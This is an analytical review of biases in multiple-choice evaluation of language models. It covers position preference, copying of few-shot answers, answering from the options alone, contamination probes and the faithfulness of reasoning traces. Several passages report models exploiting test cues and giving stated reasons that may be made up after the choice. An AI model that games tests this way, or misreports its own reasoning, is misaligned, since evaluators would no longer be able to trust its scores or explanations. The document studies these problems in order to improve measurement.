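Evaluators can also move the options around in a normal test, with the question included. The usual method is rotation, which presents each four-option item four times so that every option appears once in every position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) applies this method to 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. In one example, the question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answers A in all four orders, so it is right only when "heat" comes first.

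An item "flips" if the model's chosen option changes with the order. When an item does not flip, the model's four answers fall once on each letter, so it cannot make the overall shares of A, B, C and D uneven. Only flipping items can do that. Ok and colleagues show that a common bias score, the standard deviation of the four shares, is therefore an exact product:

bias score = flip rate × positional skew

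The flip rate is the share of items that flip, and the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those items alone.

Two different models can have the same bias score. Suppose that 40% of one model's items flip, and that it answers A to those 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. Only 8% of a second model's items flip, but it always answers A to those. Both models choose A 31% of the time overall and each other letter 23% of the time, so both have a bias score of 0.035, but the first model changes its answer on five times as many questions.

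This matters when choosing a remedy. PriDe, the method proposed by Zheng and colleagues, uses a small sample of items to estimate how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of the option it labels. It then divides the model's probabilities on each item by these estimates. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.45 and C 0.35 on an item, but its estimated preferences are 0.40 for A and 0.20 for C, the corrected answer is C. A second remedy shows the model each item with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. The next table shows the effect of each remedy on the benchmarks with at least three options.

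| Remedy | Accuracy range across key positions (points) | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in items with the same wrong answer in every order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversed orders | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe mainly reduces the skew. The answers that change with the option order no longer concentrate on one letter, but about as many answers change as before, and rankings are just as unstable. Combining reversed orders mainly reduces the flip rate, but about two in five of the items that stop flipping settle on a wrong option, which an evaluator who looked only at consistency would count as an improvement. It also leaves some preferences in place. Reversing the order swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels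 a preference that changes steadily from A to D but not a preference for the two outer options over the two inner ones.

Across all pairs of model and benchmark, flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were concentrated on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Position preference therefore seems to work largely as a tie-breaker. That would explain why Sonnet's preference is so visible when the question is missing, since the model is then unsure about nearly every item.

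For recent closed models, ordinary variation between runs can look like sensitivity to the order of the answer options. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models some MMLU questions with the options in different orders, and also repeated one order unchanged. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a different answer 1.6% of the time when the order changed and 1.7% of the time when it did not. For GPT-5.6 Terra the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna, at 21.0% and 16.8%, changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed. An evaluator who reorders the options without also repeating the original prompt could mistake randomness in the model's output for an effect of position.

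### Copying the answers in the examples

Many evaluations put a few worked examples in the prompt, and models may also follow the pattern of their answers. If the answer to every example is C, a model may choose C for the test question. NonsenseQA, a synthetic test built by Nowak and colleagues, reveals this bias. Each of its 1,000 questions consists of 5 to 20 random words and has four options of one to six random words, one of which is randomly marked correct. No model can know the answers, so scores should be about 25%.

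Nowak and colleagues gave 13 open models five examples each, and put the correct answer in the same position in the examples and the test questions. With ordinary letter labels, average accuracy ranged from 40.3% to 95.4%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored highest, and its written reasoning refers openly to the answers in the examples. Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% without mentioning them. The prompt was deliberately extreme, and normal examples with varied answers would give models much less to copy. The paper's results for the original random order are also inconsistent, with the text reporting scores near 25% for every model and the detailed table listing scores from 34% to 99%.

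The proposed protocol, Matched-and-Dashed, puts an identical dash before every option and requires the model to write out its chosen answer in full. A small language model compares the meaning of that text with each option and selects the closest match. This makes it harder for the tested model to copy a letter from the examples, and average accuracy on NonsenseQA fell to between 26.8% and 54.0%. Requiring full-text answers had a larger effect than changing the labels. The protocol does not fully remove the problem, since GPT-OSS-20B still scored 54.0%.

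The 13 models were also tested on five real benchmarks under both protocols. Moving the correct answers changed the scores much less under the new protocol, and the variance across positions fell to about a third of its old value on average. That figure probably overstates the benefit for normal use, because on four of the benchmarks the answers in the examples moved too. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the examples stayed the same and the variance fell by about half. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, it hardly fell at all.

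Accuracy also fell, partly because the old protocol had allowed inflated scores. GPT-OSS-20B's average on CommonsenseQA fell from 82.7% to 72.3%, but it lost only 2 points with the options in the benchmark's original order. Nowak and colleagues say they did not try to correct position bias. Replacing the option letters with dashes doesn't change the order of the options, so a model can still favour a position.

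### What rotation can fix

Rotation puts each option in every position equally often, so a model that chooses by position alone averages exactly 25% on a four-option test, whichever position it prefers. This takes four runs per item, or ten on MMLU-Pro. Using every possible order would take 24 runs per item on a four-option test and about 3.6 million on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator who needs only an average score can put the correct answer in a random position and run each item once, which also gives such a model an expected score of 25% on a four-option test. But a single run can't show which answers would have changed if the options were reordered.

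Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, propose tailoring the order to each model. They give the model thousands of meaningless prompts to find out which positions it prefers, and then place the key more often in those it avoids. If the model chooses position *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, the key goes there with a probability proportional to 1/*p*ⱼ, and a model that answers by habit alone scores

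*n* / Σ(1/*p*ⱼ) ≤ 1/*n*

where *n* is the number of options. The paper presents this as making luck equal for all models, but the two sides are equal only for a model with no preference. With Sonnet's preferences from the judges' exam, which were 8%, 20%, 30% and 42%, habit would earn about 17%. The method therefore penalises models with strong preferences, while random placement gives every model the same 25%.

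Some items need editing before their answer options can be reordered. "All of the above" makes little sense as the first option, and "both A and B" becomes wrong when A and B move. For this reason, Alzahrani and colleagues checked and corrected three MMLU subjects by hand.

Rotating the answer options does not remove clues in their wording. On the 400 items from the judges' exam, GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% without seeing the question when the options were in their published order, and 50.2% on average when the correct answer was placed in each position in turn. The phrase "minor everyday transactions" is recognisable as coming from the Civil Code whether it is listed first or third.

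## Does training on test questions explain the answers given without the question?

A model that finds the correct option whatever order the options are in must be responding to their content. It may recognise "minor everyday transactions" as the language of the Civil Code, or it may have seen that exam question with its answer during training. Writing new questions in the same style will solve the problem if models have memorised the test, but not if the options themselves reveal the answer, because the new questions will have the same fault.

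Cao and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation, concluding that contamination is the "primary cause" of answer bias. They base a contamination detector, OPD, on that conclusion. They used one experiment to rule out selection bias and another to limit the role of answer popularity, a model's tendency to choose the correct option regardless of the other options. Two more experiments support the contamination explanation.

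### Shuffling the options

Cao and colleagues repeated their option-only test with the four options in a random order. On ARC, average accuracy across the 17 models barely changed, from 38.37% to 38.19%, and results on the other five benchmarks were similar. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another, gave p-values between 0.20 and 0.47.

The p-values are weak evidence because the test treats the 17 scores before shuffling and the 17 after as if they came from unrelated models, so large differences between models could hide a small but consistent change. The size of the change is more convincing. If a preference for certain positions had produced much of the 13-point margin over chance on ARC, shuffling should have removed that part of the margin.

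The result also narrows down what the models could have memorised. A model that had learned only which letter was correct for each item would score at chance once the options were reordered. If contamination explains answer bias, models must remember the text of the correct option, or which option was correct in a particular set of four.

### Replacing the wrong options

In the next experiment, Cao and colleagues kept each correct option but replaced its three distractors with random ones from other questions in the same subject. They reasoned that if the correct option alone explained a model's choice, the model would still choose it among new distractors. With the new distractors, Qwen2-72B scored 35.3% on MMLU (down from 48.8%), 32.5% on C-Eval (down from 53.2%) and 30.7% on CMMLU (down from 43.9%), so it lost between 57% and 73% of its margin over chance (25%). Most models still scored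 above chance, so the researchers accept that the correct option's popularity plays some part. Because models did much better with the original four options, they speculate that the models had memorised those combinations.

But new distractors also remove any clue that comes from comparing the options. In the judges' exam, "minor everyday transactions" appears beside "various everyday transactions". Two options that differ by one word suggest that the examiner made one by altering the other, so the answer is probably one of the two. A model can use that hint without having seen the item before. The original options may also let a model work out what the question was. Balepur and colleagues found that on ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, which suggests that comparison helps.

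The experiment also does not clearly limit how much of the score popularity can explain. Suppose that a model always prefers longer options. One item has a 10-word key and 8-word distractors, another has a 3-word key and 2-word distractors, and the model gets both right. If the two items exchange distractors, the 3-word key loses to the 8-word distractors and accuracy falls to 50%, although the model's preference has not changed. Options within an item tend to share a length, topic and style, so a small difference that favours the key is easiest to detect against its own distractors. We would therefore expect Qwen2-72B's scores to fall whether the model memorised combinations of options, compares options with each other, or prefers certain kinds of option.

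### Training models on the test

In the other two experiments, Cao and colleagues contaminated models deliberately. They chose base models that scored close to chance without the question and trained them on items from MMLU, CMMLU and HellaSwag. For each benchmark, they trained one model on 1,000 random items, another on 2,000 and so on, which gave 10 models for HellaSwag and 14 for MMLU. They also trained a model on the full benchmark and tested it after every 10 training steps.

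Option-only accuracy rose with the number of items, with correlations of 0.935 on MMLU, 0.991 on CMMLU and 0.925 on HellaSwag. The correlations with the number of training steps were 0.887, 0.915 and 0.822. By the end, the models scored about as well without the question as the best of the 17 released models.

The final scores are more informative than the correlations. Suppose that training covers a share *s* of a benchmark, and that the model then answers a share *a* of the trained items and *b* of the others correctly. If the evaluator tests it on the whole benchmark, then

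expected score = *b* + *s* × (*a* − *b*)

This is a straight line in *s*, so the correlation will be close to 1 whenever training helps consistently, whether by 3 points or by 40. The correlations also come from versions of one base model with known amounts of contamination. They do not show that the released models with the most contamination had the most answer bias, because nobody measured how much of each benchmark was in those models' training data.

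In the last experiment, Cao and colleagues drew 30 subjects from each of two benchmarks, trained a model on the items from 15 of them, and measured option-only accuracy in all 30, with the other 15 serving as a control group.

| Benchmark and model | Subjects | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | Trained | 30.8% | 63.1% | 32.3 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | Untrained | 27.7% | 36.5% | 8.8 |
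| CMMLU, LLaMA-3-8B | Trained | 33.3% | 62.9% | 29.6 |
| CMMLU, LLaMA-3-8B | Untrained | 32.0% | 34.4% | 2.4 |

If the training had mainly taught the models general tricks for spotting correct options, the trained and untrained subjects should have improved by similar amounts. The trained subjects improved by 23.5 points more on MMLU and 27.2 points more on CMMLU, so most of the gain must have come from the particular items or from something specific to their subjects. Holding back half of the items in each subject would have separated these two possibilities.

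The untrained MMLU subjects are harder to explain, because their margin over chance rose from 2.7 to 11.5 points although the model had trained on none of their items. The model may have learned some general cues after all, or the two groups may contain overlapping questions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used a filter for near-duplicates that removed 4,423 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, though such a filter also removes some that only look alike. After filtering, a model that scored over 97% on the questions it had trained on got 42.2% on held-out questions, against 41.9% for a clean model. This result favours the overlap explanation, but the texts added to the training data contained only correct answers, so the model could not learn from them how correct and wrong options differ.

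### Whether it happened in released models

These training experiments show that contamination can produce answer bias as strong as in released models. They do not establish the claim that contamination is the primary cause, because other causes could produce the same scores.

The choice of models is one difficulty. LLaMA-2-7B scored near chance when given only the options before training, so it was evidently poor at using whatever clues they contain. Its failure to learn many general cues from a few thousand items is weak evidence about Qwen2-72B, which is ten times larger and has much more knowledge for judging whether an option is plausible.

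The amount of exposure also differs. Cao and colleagues made four passes over the test items at the end of training, with nothing else mixed in, and tested the models immediately. A copy of a test on the web reaches a model among trillions of other tokens, often with much of the training still to come. Bordt and colleagues added every question from four benchmarks four times to the training data of a partly trained open model, OLMo-7B. Its accuracy on those benchmarks, when it was shown the questions, rose by an average of 17 points. After they continued normal training for 13% of its remaining length, 87% of that gain had disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the smaller-scale version of this work and also found forgetting, although the effect of questions that appeared 144 times remained detectable. Models have less time to forget items that enter late in training, so a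 released model could still have had heavy exposure, but showing this would require evidence about that particular model.

Models can reach some high option-only scores without training on leaked test items. Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, a small older model, on only the options from HellaSwag's official training items, and it scored 72.1% without seeing the start of the passage. The highest score in the survey by Cao and colleagues was only slightly higher, at 74.9% for InternLM-2.5-7B on the same benchmark. Developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training items, so a model could learn HellaSwag's patterns without seeing its test items. T5 trained the same way scored close to the majority baseline on ARC, where wider knowledge probably matters more.

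Answer bias can also occur without contamination. Llama 3.3 70B did well on the WMDP biology questions when given only the answer options, although its training data reportedly predate that benchmark.

### Asking models to recall the items

If answer bias comes from memorized test items, a direct test should detect the memorization. Balepur and colleagues wrote three prompts that keep the question but make the options useless. One repeats the correct answer four times beside the letters A to D, another leaves the four options blank, and the third omits them. The model must name the correct answer's original letter, which it can do reliably only if it remembers the item. Across four models and three benchmarks, these prompts beat the majority baseline only once, by a small margin.

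The researchers note that their prompts detect only exact memorization, so they would miss a model trained on a shuffled copy of the test. The shuffling experiment by Cao and colleagues makes this limitation more serious. Option-only accuracy hardly changes when the letters move, so memorized letters were never a likely explanation for it. A model that had memorized the text of the right answer but not its letter would fail all three prompts and could still score very well given the four options without the question. The negative result therefore rules out a kind of memorization that could not have caused much of the answer bias.

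Deng, Zhao and colleagues proposed a more useful probe in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (2023). The evaluator shows the model a question and its options with one wrong option hidden, and asks for the missing text. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but would find it much harder to work out the exact wording of a wrong one. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. *MMLU-CF* (2024), which introduces replacement questions for MMLU, also gives an example of a leaked MMLU item, whereas models given the new questions without the options could only guess what the options were. Some models have clearly seen MMLU, and the failure of the letter prompts is not good evidence that they haven't.

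More recent figures are lower. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran the probe on 513 MMLU questions, and five of their six models reproduced between 13.1% and 21.4% of the hidden options exactly. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, reproduced none and answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, which suggests that the software misread its output. Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much too high. It includes any answer that shares half its words with the hidden option, and any question in which the model correctly fills in one missing word, which a fluent reader could often do.

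A model can match even the exact wording of a hidden option by guessing from the others. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, the hidden one may well be 40. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the probe to newly generated questions and still found a small share of successes, which it attributes to patterns in the options. Success rates on three existing benchmarks were substantially higher.

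Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured errors of this kind in a related test, which gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. When shown 80% of the text, models reproduced the rest word for word for 6.2% of problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition held after all seven models were trained. The test also missed contamination. Models trained on the outputs of Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall, even though earlier work had found strong signs of memorisation in its base model. A recall rate of a few per cent therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate on problems the model cannot have seen.

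### Recall of the judges' exam

Ovcharov combined a recall probe with such a comparison. The question bank became public before the models that do best without the questions were trained, so those models could have memorised it. GPT-4o served as the control because its training data reportedly end in October 2023. For each model, the table shows how far its option-only accuracy exceeds what its preference for certain answer positions would produce, how often it reproduced a hidden distractor nearly word for word, and how often it reproduced the official answer that closely when it saw only the question.

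| Model | Option-only excess (points) | Hidden distractor reproduced | Official answer reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.0 | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.5 | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 1.0% | 5.2% |

The control, GPT-4o, has the lowest figure in every column, which fits contamination, but it also refused 81% of the requests for a hidden distractor. When it did answer, it matched 5.1% of the time, even though the question bank was not yet public when its training data reportedly ended. If informed guessing succeeds at about that rate, the newer models' 8.6% and 6.4% are only slightly above it. The comparison is shaky because it rests on about four matches in fewer than 80 attempts, and GPT-4o may have attempted the easiest ones.

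A better check is whether a model scores higher without the question on items it appears to remember. Ovcharov found no such link. Gemini's option-only accuracy was 3.3 points lower on items whose distractor it had reproduced than on the rest, with a 95% interval from 20 points lower to 14 points higher. GPT-5.4's was 5.3 points lower, with a similar interval. These intervals are wide, but even a 14-point advantage on 8.6% of the items would add only about 1 point to Gemini's overall score, far less than its 24-point excess.

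Reproducing the official answer is weaker evidence of memory, because a model that knows the law may produce the same wording. It correlated weakly with better option-only results in all three models (0.08 for Gemini, 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0.18 for GPT-4o), but only GPT-4o's correlation was distinguishable from zero. Since GPT-4o is the model least likely to have seen the question bank, knowledge of the law is a better explanation for the correlation than recall.

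Ovcharov concludes that there is no evidence of recall behind the excess but admits that the control has a weakness. GPT-4o is less capable than the models it is compared with, so its low excess could reflect a lack of either exposure or ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro helps a little, because this 2026 model had ample opportunity to see the bank and its excess was only 3.1 points. Opportunity alone is therefore not enough to produce a large excess. The probes also require a model to reproduce text, while an option-only test requires it only to pick one of four options. Training could make a correct option slightly more familiar without enabling the model to recite any of the item.

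### New items with the old cues

The closest thing to a decisive experiment so far comes from natural language inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, wanted to know why models still do well on MNLI, a widely used inference benchmark, after someone deletes every noun. They measured the share of a model's margin over chance that survives:

retention = (score after deletion − chance) / (normal score − chance)

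OLMo 3 7B, for example, normally scores 88.8% on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. It retains 68% of that margin over chance without nouns, so it would still score about 71%. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, it retained only 14% of its margin.

MNLI is older and more widely copied, so memorization is an obvious possible explanation. OLMo's developers publish their training data, which allowed Talman and Chatzikyriakidis to search it for the benchmarks' text. They found the premises of 72% and 71% of items in ANLI's first two rounds, but of only 21% in MNLI, the opposite of what a simple memorization explanation would predict. Of 80 comparisons between items whose premises they had found and the rest, only 7 showed a clear difference, and those went in both directions. However, the search covered the data for the previous version of OLMo and could find only verbatim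 copies. It found long hypotheses in just 1% to 4% of cases, so the comparisons mostly test exposure to the source text. Exposure to complete items with their labels could have a different effect.

Their second approach does not require knowing what is in the training data. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models, which they did not evaluate, write new hypotheses. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as a "not" in every contradiction. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 items in the MNLI style and 148 without the cues. The table gives retention after nouns are removed.

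| Model | Original MNLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 54% | 45% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 50% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 52% | 37% |

All eight models retained more on new items in the style of MNLI than on the original items, the opposite of what we would expect if memory of MNLI made them robust. They also retained more on the MNLI-style items than on those without cues, though for DeepSeek the difference was small. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested retained less on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the items without cues (62% to 74%).

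This is good evidence that the models use cues, but the new items are not a perfect match for the old. They are easier, most had only one volunteer to check them, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues tend to be longer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also do not rule out that the closed models had memorised some of MNLI. The result may not carry over to multiple choice, because deleting nouns leaves much of the input in place, whereas an option-only test removes the whole question.

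### An experiment that would settle it

For multiple choice, an evaluator would need two batches of questions from the same source. One should appear before the training of a recent model and the other after it. The evaluator would also need an earlier model whose training ended before either batch appeared, and would give both models only the options. The effect of exposure is then

(recent model on old batch − recent model on new batch) − (earlier model on old batch − earlier model on new batch)

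Suppose the recent model scores 50% on the old batch and 47% on the new one, while the earlier model scores 32% and 31%. Exposure then accounts for about 2 of the recent model's 25 points above chance on the old batch, and reading the options accounts for the rest. If the recent model scored only 33% on the new batch, exposure would account for 16 points.

Both batches must come from the same source because examiners differ in how much their distractors give away. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, took its older and newer material from different sites. It compared accuracy on Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with accuracy on Hacker News threads from early 2026, and found no consistent advantage for the older material across 18 models. But the two sites differ in topics and style, so easier recent threads could have hidden an effect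 of memory, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out contamination.

The earlier model must also be good enough to use the clues in the options. If it scores 25% on both batches, its scores cannot show whether one batch has more obvious distractors. Ovcharov had the same problem with GPT-4o, and it will recur whenever the strongest models are also the newest.

An examining body could avoid it by writing a single pool of questions, publishing a random half with the answers, and keeping the other half secret until developers had trained their next models. The two halves would differ only by chance, so the evaluator could compare the new model's scores on them directly, without needing an earlier model. With 1,000 questions in each half, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be at most about 4.4 points, which is small enough to show whether recall accounts for most of an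 excess as large as Gemini's.

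## Is answering from the options alone always a fault?

A model that has never seen a test item can still pick the correct answer from the options alone if they contain clues. It might choose the longest option, or it might use knowledge of the subject to infer the question. Both count equally towards option-only accuracy, although only the first plainly indicates a fault in the test.

### Four ways to find the key

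The crudest way to answer from the options alone is to rely on the wording of a single option. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a biology item that asks which components of eukaryotic cells bacteria lack. Nine of its ten options list three components, and the correct one lists six. A model that prefers long options will choose it without knowing any biology. A model might also have learned that options containing "not" are usually wrong.

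Some cues appear only when the options are compared. A chemistry item in the same benchmark asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume. Nine of the ten options are in joules per kelvin. The correct answer, "0", is the only one without a unit.

A model can also eliminate options it knows are false. In their 2025 study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues quote a model that rejected options on a school science item because spiders do not eat grass and rabbits do not eat mice. On the Ukrainian judges' exam, a reader who knows the Civil Code can likewise discard an option that misstates it.

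The most demanding method is question inference, in which the model reconstructs the missing question and then answers it. One item in the same study had the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It predicted that a test was more likely to ask about renewable resources, and correctly chose trees. As this example shows, a model can combine several methods in one answer.

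### What a classifier can learn from the options

To find out how much the options reveal about the correct answer, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick it from the options alone. If a benchmark had its own training items, they used those. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

The table introduces two benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its second version pairs each correct answer with one wrong answer. MMMU-Pro asks about images, which the classifier did not see either. The last column gives the share of items that the classifier would need to solve to reach its score if it guessed the rest at random.

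| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Share solved, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The classifier had not trained on the items it was tested on, but some of them may have been in Qwen3-4B's original training data. Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, which scored about as well on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA v2 and MMLU but failed to learn the ten-option benchmarks at all. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, at least on those three benchmarks where DeBERTa scored about as well.

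Options written by language models seem to reveal more about the correct answer than options written by examiners. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU questions, and its share in the last column is nearly twice that of MMLU. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the classifier reached 61%.

For a two-option test, the score translates directly into a measure of how far correct and wrong options differ. Take all the pairs of options with the correct one first, and then the same pairs with the correct one second. The best possible classifier would tell these two sets apart with

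accuracy = ½ × (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. An accuracy of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 therefore means that *d* is at least about 0.66. A better classifier could only raise this figure, so the score is a lower bound on how much the options give away.

Chandak and colleagues also treat the accuracies as a lower bound on the share of items that can be solved without the question, but accuracy also includes lucky guesses. A classifier could score 39% on MMLU, which has four options per item, by solving 19% of the items and guessing on the rest.

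### What a model does when it can see the question

These scores describe the dataset rather than a model taking the test, because such a model has usually not had this training. Without the question, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when only prompted and 41% after training.

A model may also ignore a cue in the options when it has the question. Chandak and colleagues show how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered the entropy item when given both the question and the options. It calculated the change for the gas alone, 2.88 joules per kelvin, and left out the surroundings, which lose as much entropy as the gas gains. It then picked the closest option, 3.2, although choosing the odd one out would have given it the right answer.

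One example does not show how common this is, but Chandak and colleagues accept that models do not always exploit such cues when they have the question. They cite *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024), which uses a contrast set, meaning related items built so that a cue that helps on one will mislead on another. Models' written reasoning also suggests this. When Balepur and colleagues gave models the question, shallow cues still appeared in the reasoning, but usually after the model had solved the item. On a question about a turtle, for instance, a model noted that some of the speeds offered were implausibly fast.

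However, models do seem to benefit from seeing the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks in five formats, which differ in whether the model sees options and whether it reasons before or after seeing them. Multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for downstream performance as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. This benefit does not show that the models used cues in the wording, because they can exploit the options in other ways. Choosing the closest number, as Gemma did, would let a model answer correctly even if its calculation was slightly off. An option-only test cannot detect this strategy, because it requires the question.

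### Testing single options and invented questions

In their 2024 paper, Balepur and colleagues tried to separate cues in single options from comparisons between them. They showed the model one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. To compare the results with ordinary four-option accuracy, they gave each item a score:

- 1/*m* if the model accepted *m* options, including the correct one
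- 0 if it accepted only wrong options
- 1/4 if it rejected all four

A model that accepts the correct option and one distractor therefore scores 1/2, as it would by guessing between them. The models scored lower on ARC and MMLU when given one option at a time, so cues in single options could not fully explain their success there. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher with one option at a time, so such cues may be enough to explain their success.

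Balepur and colleagues then tested question inference by having the model write a question to fit the four options and then answer its own question. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering directly from the options. When they replaced the invented question with a random one from the same benchmark, accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions carried useful information. But there was only moderate agreement between the two methods on which items the model got right (a mean kappa of 0.32), which suggests that models also use other strategies.

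The researchers read 100 of the questions that LLaMA-2 had invented for ARC, 50 from cases where it chose the correct option and 50 from cases where it did not. Of the 50 from correct cases, 43 could be answered from the options, and 18 of those (42%) had the same meaning as the original question. None of the questions from incorrect cases had the same meaning as the original. Recovering the original question therefore cannot explain the other 32 correct answers.

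### Reading the models' reasoning

Newer models write out their reasoning, which researchers can then examine. For the 2025 study, one researcher read 180 option-only reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, and sorted the strategies into five types. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed on 93% of the labels. Four of the types involve some skill: recalling facts, eliminating false options, naming properties that the options share, and inferring the question. The fifth is relying on shallow cues, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

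Traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but this was less clear on MMLU. Traces that inferred a question were no more successful than the rest on either benchmark, but they succeeded more often when the inferred question matched the real one. On ARC, the two questions matched in 83% of successes and 9% of failures, and on MMLU they matched in 77% and 13%.

Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because a model that recovers the real question will usually answer it correctly, so matches should be rare among failures. A model that picked the correct option for some other reason can also infer the question from it. For example, a model that picked trees at random from a list with oil, coal and aluminum could easily guess that the question was about renewable resources. The 83% therefore shows that models can often identify the missing question, but not that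 they found the answer by doing so.

Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on whether the traces can be believed:

- Models kept the answer they had given without reasoning far more often than chance, so the reasoning did not come from a completely different process.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. It could not tell whether that option was correct.
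- The researchers altered the options of 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the correct one or replacing an option with "banana". The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

These checks could expose a badly misleading trace, but a plausible explanation made up after the choice would pass the first two. The third used obvious changes, and a trace that mentions a banana might still leave out a slight preference for long options. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence".

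A better test is to change an item in a way that should affect the model's answer if its reasoning trace is accurate. One ARC item asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose "car engine" from a list that also included a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Its stated reason was that the engine was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle, as would be expected if it had relied on that reason. This is a single case, but an evaluator could repeat the procedure on hundreds of items.

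### Counting only the bad shortcuts

*BenchMarker* uses a rule to separate shallow strategies from skilled ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer an item without seeing the question, then guess what the question was. A language model judge compares each guess with the original. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if a majority of the three models answer correctly but guess a question that does not match the original.

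In the example illustrating the rule, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model uses a shortcut if it picks the can because it is the only drink, but not if it infers a question about recycling from the fact that the other three are hard to dispose of.

The rule greatly reduces the number of suspect items on most benchmarks. The table shows results for seven of the twelve benchmarks that the toolkit's developers audited. AQuA consists of algebra problems.

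| Benchmark | Answered without the question | Reported as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| OpenBookQA | 51% | 21% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| AQuA | 22% | 20% |

On 271 items labelled by people, the best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the human label 82% of the time (a kappa of 0.61). Two human annotators agreed with each other on 84% of a smaller sample, so the judge is about as consistent as a person. But the annotators judged whether two questions matched, not whether a model had used a shortcut. The judge's instructions are also lenient, because they tell it to excuse an item if someone who knew the answer to the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

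TruthfulQA shows how the rule can fail. One of its items asks what will happen to someone who gazes at their handsome reflection in a lake, and several of the options restate the whole situation and add an outcome, so inferring the question from them takes no skill. The toolkit's prompt asks for the answer first and the question second, so a model could choose the odd one out, copy the question from the options and be cleared of using a shortcut.

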